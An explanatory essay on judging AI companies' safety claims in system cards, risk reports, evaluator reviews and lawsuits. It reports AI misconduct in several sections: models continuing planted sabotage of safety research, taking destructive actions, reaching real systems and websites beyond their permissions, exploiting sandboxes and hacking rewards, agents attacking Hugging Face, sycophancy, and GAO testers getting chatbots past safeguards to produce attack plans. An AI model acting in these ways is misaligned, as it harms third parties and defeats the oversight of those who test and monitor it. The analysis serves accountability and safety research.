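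Jensen (2008) notes in *Scientific uncertainty in news coverage of cancer research* that journalists rarely report a study's limitations. In his experiment with 601 people, readers trusted both scientists and journalists more when articles included those limitations, especially when they came from the scientists who did the research. If findings about cancer news also apply to AI companies, hedging need not make a company less credible.

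Critics' claims need to be read as carefully as companies' claims. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's February report does not adequately support its conclusion. A headline saying METR had found the risk to be high would replace this criticism of the argument with a claim for which METR offered no evidence.

The form of the hedge also matters. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found that telling people about uncertainty reduced their trust only slightly. Most of the reduction came from verbal statements of uncertainty, while numerical ranges had little effect.

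### Telling a useful hedge from an empty one

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) is a close reading of eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It doesn't count hedges, so it can't show which company hedges most, but it does distinguish caveats that limit a claim from those that a company merely adds at the end of a section.

Samadi's best example is Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for weapons risk. The uncertainty changed what the company did. If a company admits that it can't rule out a danger but acts as it would have otherwise, readers should ask what purpose the admission served.

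Samadi also praises OpenAI for warning in its card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, that its tests gave only a lower bound on potential risk. This hedge is useful because it gives the direction of the likely error, but it doesn't give the size. Almost any company could also attach it to almost any test of a model's abilities.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 hedges more specifically. The company considers the model's help "limited" for people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but says it is uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of people who already have the expertise. Readers can tell which group the claim covers and where the doubt lies, and an experiment in which novices got a great deal of help would contradict the claim.

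A useful hedge usually applies to only one claim. "No safeguard is perfect" is true of both strong and weak safeguards, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The more detail a hedge gives about what the company didn't test, which way the result might be wrong and what the company did about it, the less likely it is to fit another claim.

Anthropic's sentence about jailbreaks could pass both tests with some additions. With invented figures, it might read: "By 1 September we had rated 40 reported jailbreaks of Fable 5.1. We rated the most severe one medium, because it worked on only one kind of attack. In a separate exercise, our testers found four of the five serious weaknesses we had planted." This version doesn't reveal how any of the jailbreaks work, which should ease any worry the company has about encouraging attackers. It could also be shown to be false in several ways, so readers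 have more reason to believe it if nobody does so.

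## Summaries that say more than the results, and results left out

A system card can mislead readers even if the company words every sentence carefully, because many of them will read the summary and skip the other 200 pages. The company's choice of which results to put in the summary therefore matters as much as the wording.

### Spin in medical research

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes results look better than they are through emphasis, without a false statement. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* describes a typical case, in which a cancer trial fails on the outcome it was meant to test and the researchers emphasise a secondary outcome or one subgroup of patients instead. Even if a drug does nothing, researchers who check 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant"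 result.

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues measured how common spin was in trials published in December 2006 whose main result was not statistically significant. According to *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients*, 72 of 205 trials fit that description. The team found spin in 49 of the 72 abstracts (68%) and 44 of the main texts (61%). A third of the abstracts had a high level of spin in their conclusions. These figures are for trials with disappointing results, where authors have the most reason to use spin, not for medical papers in general. According to *“Spin” in wound care research*, Boutron and colleagues thought spin could come from ignorance or unconscious bias as well as from an intent to deceive.

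Boutron and colleagues later ran a randomised experiment to test whether spin changes what readers believe. They gave each of 300 cancer researchers an abstract of a trial whose main result was not significant. Half read an abstract with spin, and half read a version rewritten without it. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reports that those who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They did so even though they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous.

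The effect was modest, and the interval nearly reaches zero. The experiment also measured opinions of an abstract, not decisions about patients. But the participants were specialists, so a journalist reading about AI may be easier to mislead.

Peer review offers limited protection against spin. In a study cited by *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy*, reviewers missed the spin in nearly 80% of the papers, and 15% of the reviewers asked the authors to add some. System cards usually don't go through peer review.

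Boutron and colleagues could recognise spin because a trial normally has a primary outcome, which researchers should choose before they see the data. A system card has dozens of tests and no primary outcome, so a company can choose which ones to put in its summary after seeing the results. The nearest substitute for a primary outcome is the set of tests that the company emphasised in its previous system card.

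### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* presents the main findings of a study by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The researchers compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documents and didn't test the models.

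They found that Mythos 5 had got worse in three areas, and that Anthropic had reported this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In their view, this was the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than its evidence showed. The card supports some of this criticism:

| Area | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | In Anthropic's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing sabotage of safety research that had already begun | 14% | 2% | 1% | Not mentioned |
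| Browser prompt injections that succeeded, with the safeguards then in use | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | Not mentioned |
| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt | 54% | 70% | 61% | "Some regressions" |

The sabotage figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic published at length. The institute gave each model a record in which an AI agent had already started to undermine safety research, and checked whether the model continued. Simula reports only that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. It leaves out the planted record and the finding that Mythos 5 never sabotaged research when it started from scratch. A reader of Simula's article could easily think the model does this unprompted, so the critics' own summary goes further than the result.

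The result still belonged in Anthropic's summary. The institute called the increase "noteworthy" because a model that starts behaving badly for some ordinary reason may then continue to do so. It also warned that models might never encounter such a record in real use.

Anthropic's account of Mythos 5's alignment becomes more reassuring as its documents get shorter. In the card's list of key findings, Anthropic says the model more readily continues planted misbehaviour, but that it doesn't consider this "fully novel or actively dangerous". The summary omits this finding and calls the model roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", without mentioning in that sentence Mythos Preview, which did better. This description is accurate for Anthropic's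 automated audit, the test it refers to.

The word "still" has a similar effect in Anthropic's summary, which says that Mythos 5 "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions". It suggests an old problem that hasn't gone away. But in the relevant section, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 behaved destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and with wider effects, and calls this an apparent regression. Even in a test built to provoke such behaviour, only 1–2% of sessions were flagged.

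On prompt injection, Anthropic called Mythos 5 "broadly" comparable to the two earlier models. It cited the coding and computer use results, where Mythos 5 fell between them, and a record low score on a Gray Swan benchmark. It left out the browser result, where attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. Anthropic had a good answer to that result, since the new safeguards it planned to deploy stopped every attack in the same test, and it could have reported both facts in one sentence.

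Simula's claim that Mythos 5 and its safeguards are less effective against prompt injection is too broad. Without safeguards, 0.45% of the coding attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8.

Simula's criticism is weakest on self-harm, since Anthropic did mention the decline in its summary. The scores for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview have margins of error of 14 and 13 points. If these are independent 95% margins, the margin on the difference is about 19 points, so the 16-point fall could be due to chance. However, Anthropic's own experts also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker in these conversations. Anthropic added in the summary that an updated system prompt for Claude.ai had "largely" dealt with the problems, and Fable 5 scored 96% there. The prompt was less effective at stopping the model from sometimes endorsing self-harm as an effective way of coping.

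Simula also criticised a safeguard that made Fable 5 perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling users. It was aimed at people developing rival AI models. According to the card's list of changes, Anthropic replaced it two days after publication with one that hands such requests to an Opus model, as Fable 5's other safeguards do. Simula's article describes only the original safeguard.

The researchers don't think the pattern is unique to Anthropic. They found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI didn't comment in that model's card on a sharp rise in successful prompt injections. They also rate Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training.

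### "With some differences"

In a smaller example, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its September card that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing, "with some differences". In these tests, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers a conversation towards something harmful. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

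About sixty pages later, Anthropic names three areas where Mythos 5.1 did worse when used through the API without a system prompt: tracking and surveillance, biological weapons, and violent extremism. It gives the percentages in a chart but not in the text. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reads the chart as showing that appropriate behaviour on biological weapons fell from 94% to 73%. On those figures, the share of conversations that went wrong rose from 6% to 27%.

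But the commentary compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5, while Anthropic's summary compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5. Using Fable 5.1 instead of Mythos 5.1 makes no difference, because Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards that separate the two products. The choice between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may matter a lot, because in June Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers on and Mythos 5 without them. The September card repeats some of Fable 5's June API scores exactly, such as 96.94% on single harmful requests, so Anthropic probably reused those results.

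If it did the same for biological weapons, the 94% is for a system with filters and the 73% is for one without, so some of the 21-point fall would come from the missing filters rather than from a change in the model. Mythos 5 is the right baseline because neither it nor the new model had filters. Anthropic's text confirms that Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, but not that the fall was 21 points.

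"About as well" can be true of the whole test even if one area fell that far. If a test has ten areas with equal weight, gains of about 2.3 points in nine of them cancel a loss of 21 in the tenth. The average would stay about the same, but few people would accept slightly better answers on nine milder subjects in exchange for much worse ones on biological weapons.

The practical effect was probably smaller than the API figures suggest. On Claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the commentary gives 92% for Fable 5 and 89% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also says its production safeguards helped reduce the declines.

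Three weeks later, Anthropic was clearer in the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5.5, writing that the model had improved in conversations about biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. That sentence is 18 words long, the same length as the vaguer one about Mythos 5.1.

### How to notice what is missing

Readers can check a vague summary against the results in the document, but to notice a result the company left out, they need something else to compare the document with.

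The easiest comparison is with the company's previous report, starting with the contents pages. Anthropic's June card had sections on the UK institute's sabotage tests, on destructive actions in coding, and on a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs. In each, the new model did worse than Opus 4.8 in some respect. In the vending simulation, for example, Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. The September card has no sections with these headings, so readers can't tell from the contents page whether Mythos 5.1 improved on the 14%.

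That doesn't show that Anthropic hid anything. It may have covered some of the same behaviour in its general audit, and an outside tester may not have had time to examine the new model. Companies also have to retire old tests. It helps when they give a reason, as Anthropic did in June when it dropped half of a Gray Swan benchmark. It explained in a footnote that this half concerned malicious users, while the section was about attacks by third parties.

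Comparing a company's report with its rivals' reports shows what it could have published. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares what companies publish about monitorability, which is how well developers can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI became the first company to include in a standard release a measure of how much this reasoning helps a monitor catch misbehaviour. It later reported a notable decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind has published detailed results for Gemini 4 Argon. A company that publishes nothing on the subject would find it hard to argue that such results can't be released.

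Anthropic reports similar measures but defines them differently, so it is still hard to say which company's models are easiest to monitor. The audit's own scores also have a weakness, because two of its authors assigned them in consultation with outside researchers instead of having several people score the companies independently.

Comparing a company's disclosures with its rivals' can give the opposite impression from comparing them with its own earlier cards. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, although it still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google.

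When every company leaves out the same thing, readers can spot the omission only by checking against a reporting standard. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, many of them about data, computing and use rather than safety. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the indicators also changed. The individual indicators are more useful than the total for judging a safety claim. For example, every major developer fell short on the indicator about overlap between test questions and training data, so readers should allow for some contamination in any company's benchmark scores.

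In 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards, a format for reporting who carried out an evaluation, what they covered, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The UK institute's account of Mythos 5 does well on most of these. It describes the version tested, the settings and the limits of the findings, and discloses that the institute developed some of its methods with Anthropic. But it doesn't give the number of runs behind the 14%, so readers can't work out a margin of error.

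*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies a standard to published results, gathering a model's scores from many organisations and flagging missing information. For GPT-5 it found 213 results on 118 benchmarks, and 202 of the results were missing the temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are), the limit on answer length, or both. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since OpenAI doesn't let users set the temperature for GPT-5's reasoning models. *Evaluation Cards* also marks benchmarks for which only the developer has reported a score.

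It puts competing scores side by side, which may be its most useful feature for spotting spin. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. A company could truthfully quote only the highest, but the lowest implies about 14 times as many wrong answers. STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests, covers a narrower field in more depth.

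### Does criticism punish openness?

Companies can object that this kind of scrutiny falls hardest on those that publish most. Simula could criticise the sabotage result only because Anthropic had published it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* recounts that Anthropic also disclosed in September that about half of the computer-use environments in which it trained its models had rewarded hacking or made it possible. A company that had never checked its environments would have had nothing to disclose. If openness brings only bad publicity, companies will publish less.

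The objection is right about the incentive, but critics can partly fix it by treating a missing result as unknown rather than good. Suppose two companies each run 20 tests, and each company's model gets worse on three. One company publishes all 20 results, and the other publishes five chosen at random. The second company has a 40% chance of showing no declines. If it picked its best five results instead, it would certainly show none. Critics who count published failures would then rank the second company above the first, although the two models did equally well.

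Critics can also give credit for disclosure while criticising the summary, as Simula did. The complaint about the browser result is that Anthropic reported it on page 97 but left it out of the summary on page 4, and a company can correct that without disclosing anything more. Medical journals face the same problem, and no one there accepts full tables as an excuse for a misleading abstract.

### Do checklists reward length?

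Another objection is that standards encourage companies to treat reporting as a checklist. IBM came first in the 2025 transparency index with 95 points, which shows that it documents its models thoroughly, but not that its models are the safest or its tests the hardest to pass. A company could also meet a long checklist with a long document in which the important results are harder to find. For example, the UK institute's 14% figure is on page 130 of a card with more than 300 pages.

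A high score is therefore a poor reason to believe a safety claim. A low score is more informative because it shows what information a reader needs but can't find. Standards also don't have to require long reports. The two settings missing from most of the GPT-5 results would fit on one line, and so would the number of runs behind the 14%.

A standard could also require a company's summary to list every result that got worse by more than the margin of error. In June, that rule would have required Anthropic to include the browser result, where attackers had succeeded in 25 of 129 environments against Mythos 5 and in 8 against Mythos Preview. It would not have required Anthropic to mention the fall in the self-harm score, which it mentioned anyway. Anthropic would have had to ask the institute how many runs it had done before applying the rule to the sabotage result.

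## What later evidence showed about past claims

A company's past claims help readers judge how far to trust its next one, if they can find out whether those claims held up. The company is best placed to discover its own mistakes because it holds the logs, but it also decides what to publish. Outside testers choose their own targets, though many see only the finished product. Courts and regulators can demand internal documents, but their cases begin as accusations and may take years to settle.

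### Mistakes that companies disclosed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Its release notes described the model as more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward effective outcomes". Users soon found that it flattered them and agreed with poor ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had also fed users' anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

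The update scored well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. It also had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

A user trial is a poor way to detect that a model flatters users. If 60% of people prefer the reply that flatters them, a trial that counts preferences will record flattery as an improvement, and a larger trial will only make that result look more certain.

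A list of the behaviours OpenAI had tested could have warned readers, because sycophancy would have been missing from it, but the release notes contained no test results. In *2nd May 2025* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison highlights OpenAI's statement that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launch. OpenAI had published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, so anyone who relied on it in April 2025 was relying on tests of an older version.

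Anthropic corrected a claim about scope much faster. On 7 April 2026, it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system, and that some of its statements about risk concerned failures similar to those it had seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

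A system can perform much worse than one of its components. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the sabotage in the work it checks, but it checks only 60% of the model's work, and staff act in time on 80% of its alerts. The system would stop about 46% of the sabotage. Readers of the original version could have asked which parts of the system the red team had attacked.

In cybersecurity tests in 2026, testers wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Several models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, then gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected.

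The false instruction makes the incidents harder to interpret, because a model with good reason to treat everything it can reach as part of an exercise may attack a real company without any sign of ill intent. The incidents are therefore only moderate evidence about the models' goals, though they strongly suggest that people had failed to check the test environment.

These incidents led Anthropic to raise its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August. They did not prove the June rating wrong, since nothing catastrophic happened, but that rating depended partly on the company's ability to notice serious misbehaviour.

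Suppose a reader in June saw a 10% chance that Anthropic's monitoring had serious gaps. Suppose also that incidents like these had a 50% chance of escaping notice with such gaps and a 5% chance without them. After the disclosure, the reader should put the chance of serious gaps at about 53%. In June, the reader didn't know what share of traffic Anthropic monitored. It sampled only 0.2% of the traffic that the incidents came from, and a reader who knew that would have had less confidence in a clean record.

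The new rating doesn't affect the similar conclusion that Bowman and colleagues reached in October 2025, because they assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by that summer. A claim about those models can be right even if later models are more dangerous.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found faulty sandbox settings that models had made use of, but no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources it wasn't meant to have. This finding covers only evaluations that Anthropic ran inside its own sandbox tooling, not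 tests that a partner runs elsewhere.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

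OpenAI also published a series of incidents, the best known from July 2026, when agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 16 October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reported that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

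### The GAO's covert tests

Outsiders can contradict a company's claim without its cooperation. Nasr and colleagues did so by breaking defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero, and other researchers did so by redoing Meta's cybersecurity tests. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and it released the results on 18 November.

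GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four products gave its testers feasible attack plans in scenarios involving a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards reacted in every case, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers got around them with common techniques. Each product took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

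These results are worrying because the attack budget was so small. But GAO randomly assigned each product to one scenario and labelled the products A to D in its results table. Readers of the summary therefore can't match a plan to a product. Even if they could, they couldn't rank the products, because two had a different task from the other two.

The sample is also tiny. If every product had the same chance of producing a plan under these conditions, four plans in four tests would be consistent with a true rate as low as 47%. For any single product, one plan in one test is consistent with a rate as low as 5%. The tests show that a determined user can cause such failures, but not how often they happen.

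GAO found that the information wasn't new, but that the products had combined it into viable plans in hours rather than weeks or months. That difference in speed matters more than whether the facts were already available, but the summary doesn't describe a control group that tried the same task without AI. A control group would show how much time the products saved and whether the plans were better.

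GAO didn't set out to test a particular company's statement. Its results contradict the claim that safeguards reliably stop a persistent user, but companies generally avoid making that claim. Google, for instance, had already admitted in its Gemini 3 card that jailbreaks were an unsolved problem. The results don't refute Anthropic's claims about its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, since neither of GAO's scenarios involved such a weapon. A customer who had read only that a product had strong safeguards could have asked how long those safeguards would hold against common techniques, and on which subjects.

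The companies replied that they "will continue to improve the safety of their platforms", according to GAO's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). As GAO summarises it, the reply neither disputes nor explains the findings.

### How far outside evaluators can check a claim

GAO could test the products without permission, but it couldn't inspect the companies' monitoring or their unreleased models. An evaluator needs an agreement with the company to inspect those, and the terms affect how much readers can rely on the evaluator's conclusions.

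METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise to assess the danger from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR unusually broad access, including to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. METR also reviewed non-public evidence and surveyed 349 technical staff about how they use AI at work.

Giving outside evaluators access is of limited use to the public if the company can edit their findings. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but "had no editorial control". METR added that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers still can't see the withheld evidence, but they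 know that METR has seen it and doesn't think it would change those conclusions.

A veto would be worse than a redaction. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block two of the critical ones. Readers will see two critical reviews out of eight, or 25%, when the true share is 40%. They can't correct for this unless the evaluators can say that a review was blocked.

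The company usually makes the first decision about what to redact. Anthropic's policy is to show redacted passages of its risk reports to an internal team and some outside reviewers, and ask them whether the redactions are appropriate. For its updated review of the February 2026 report on automated research, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

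These arrangements allow evaluators to check different kinds of claims:

| Claim | Tester with only the public product | Reviewer with the full report | Evaluator with internal models and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards withstand a persistent user | Can test it | Can check the company's method | Can test it with and without each safeguard |
| The evidence supports a "low" rating | Can check only the published argument | Can check the whole argument | Can also look for evidence the company left out |
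| Monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour | Cannot test it | Can check how the company describes it | Can plant misbehaviour and see who notices |
| No model has escaped from a test | Cannot check it | Can ask how the company searched | Can repeat the search, as far as the records go |

Even with the best access, an evaluator can't inspect everything a company does in a month, or find evidence of an incident in records that are missing. An evaluator that depends on future access may also hesitate to offend the company, though METR's rejection of Anthropic's reasoning in February 2026 suggests that evaluators sometimes disagree anyway.

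### Claims that outside work supported

Outside work has also supported safety claims. In a report published on 11 February 2026, Anthropic said there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work or its users' work. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted report and broadly agreed, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the evidence and that some misbehaviour could have gone undetected. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, before METR published its review, and METR expected Anthropic to make the same changes to the public version.

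METR's agreement is less independent than if it had rerun all the tests itself, because much of the evidence came from Anthropic. It is still significant evidence, because METR saw the redacted text and was free to disagree, as it did that same spring about the risk from automated research.

In its November review, METR accepted that this risk was low too, but doubted Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was below the early warning threshold. In Anthropic's record, the risk rating therefore counts as supported and the threshold claim as disputed.

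Epoch AI's review supported the claim that Mythos Preview was dangerously good at exploiting software flaws, but not the claim that it was also much better at finding them.

### Lawsuits over safety statements

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of strict control and constant oversight in its tests of experimental models. According to the state, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. No court has yet tested these allegations.

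"Constant oversight" could mean that a person watches every test, or only that a program records it. If OpenAI did use such a phrase, readers needed to know how soon a person would see an alert and whether that person could stop the test. Even if a system records continuously, a person might not see an alert for an hour or for three days.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026), the state claims that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, which would be about a third of the total if all 27 are among the 80. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes at least 80 incidents as undisclosed, which mistakes the total for the number undisclosed. The total also doesn't show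 how serious the incidents were. Depending on how OpenAI defines it, a loss of control could range from a blocked attempt to a breach of another company's systems.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The attorney general complained that the company had answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

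OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the lawsuit targets an issue faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's incidents lend this some support, but a comparison with rivals doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI's oversight was weaker than it had said. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI also announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, as Mills reports. That could make future claims easier to check, if the evaluators are free to publish their findings.

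A month earlier, on 14 October, eight states had filed separate lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety for ordinary users. They were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT, which OpenAI claims is safe, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. These allegations are also untested.

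OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, and added that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). "Industry-leading" compares OpenAI with its rivals, so it could be true even if the protections often failed. A parent would need to know how often the model responds badly to a teenager in distress, how OpenAI measured this, and how many teenagers its age checks miss.

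OpenAI also told reporters that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Neither figure rules out serious harm to a minority. If 2% of teenage users spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent eight minutes, the average would still be about 14 minutes. The second figure doesn't exclude other uses, since a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it.

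If these cases reach trial, the states will have to show that some conversations went badly and connect them to what OpenAI told consumers. A general statement that a product is safe is harder to prove false than a specific failure rate. The cases could also settle without a court deciding whether the claims were true.

### The FTC and California's ban on false statements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023 with a long demand for documents. Among other things, it asked how the company dealt with false and harmful statements that its models made about people. In September 2025, as part of a study, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. A demand for documents can reveal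 evidence that nobody else could get, but it isn't a finding that a company did anything wrong.

Workado, a smaller company, advertised that its program could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the program was right only 53% of the time on general text, little better than a coin toss, because the underlying model suited only academic writing. Workado settled in 2025 and agreed not to make such claims without good evidence. Customers could have avoided the mistake by asking what kind of text the 98% applied to.

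The ban on false statements in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is aimed more directly at system cards and risk reports. It forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

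The law exempts a company's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a company that ran careful tests and turned out to be wrong. It also means that a prosecutor challenging a "very low" rating would have to show what the company knew when it published the rating, not just that something bad happened later.

The first page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than this ban. Those laws don't require the state to show that an incident could have killed 50 people.

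Liability could make companies' claims vaguer. A company that says it monitors 95% of its agents' work risks a lawsuit if the true figure is 60%, while one that says it has "robust monitoring" faces much less risk. The law partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, whose commitments are often specific enough to check. But it doesn't require a number for every risk, and companies' lawyers may advise against volunteering one.

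### Why failures are easier to find than claims that held

News coverage gives a distorted picture of how often safety claims fail. A chatbot that helps plan an attack makes headlines, but one that refuses for another month doesn't. Let *f* be the share of claims that fail, *a* the chance that a failed claim gets reported, and *b* the chance that a claim that held gets reported. The share of failures among the reported claims is:

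*fa* / [*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*]

If 10% of safety claims fail, and the press reports half of those but only 2% of the claims that held, about 74% of the claims in the news will be ones that failed. A reader who took the news as a fair sample would think safety claims fail more than seven times as often as they do.

Differences in how hard companies look for incidents, and in how much they publish, also distort the record. Suppose two companies each had 50 incidents, and one found 45 while the other found 5. If both published everything they found, the more diligent company would look nine times as dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in so many of the cases from 2026 partly because they searched for incidents and published some of them. A company with no published incidents may be safer, or it may not have looked for any.

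The record can also make companies look better than they are, because they choose which claims to publish and some failures may never be discovered. California's figures suggest that the public did not know about most of OpenAI's losses of control at the time of the lawsuit.

### A fair way to score a company's record

To score a company's past safety claims fairly, an outsider would need to choose the claims before anyone knows how they turned out. The outsider could take every safety claim in the summaries of the company's system cards for one year and write down what evidence would contradict each one. Claims that no evidence could contradict would go into a separate group. The outsider would then search equally hard for later evidence on all the others, including the dull ones.

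In this invented example, two companies each published 40 claims:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Later evidence supported the claim | 18 | 6 |
| Later evidence contradicted it | 4 | 1 |
| No later evidence yet | 10 | 3 |
| No evidence could contradict it | 8 | 30 |
| Failures among claims with later evidence | 18% (4 of 22) | 14% (1 of 7) |

Company B has the lower failure rate, but three-quarters of its claims were too vague to be proven false. Only 10 of its claims were specific enough to check, compared with 32 of Company A's. Ten of those 32 have no later evidence. A's failure rate would fall to about 13% if all ten turned out to be true and rise to 44% if all ten turned out to be false. B's rate could range from 10% to 40% in the same way, so these figures can't show which company is more reliable.

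Companies could improve their scores by publishing many claims that are easy to keep, such as a promise to release a report by a certain date. One remedy is to give a separate score to the claims a company used to justify releasing a model. A failure of one of those claims should count for more than a wrong figure in an appendix.

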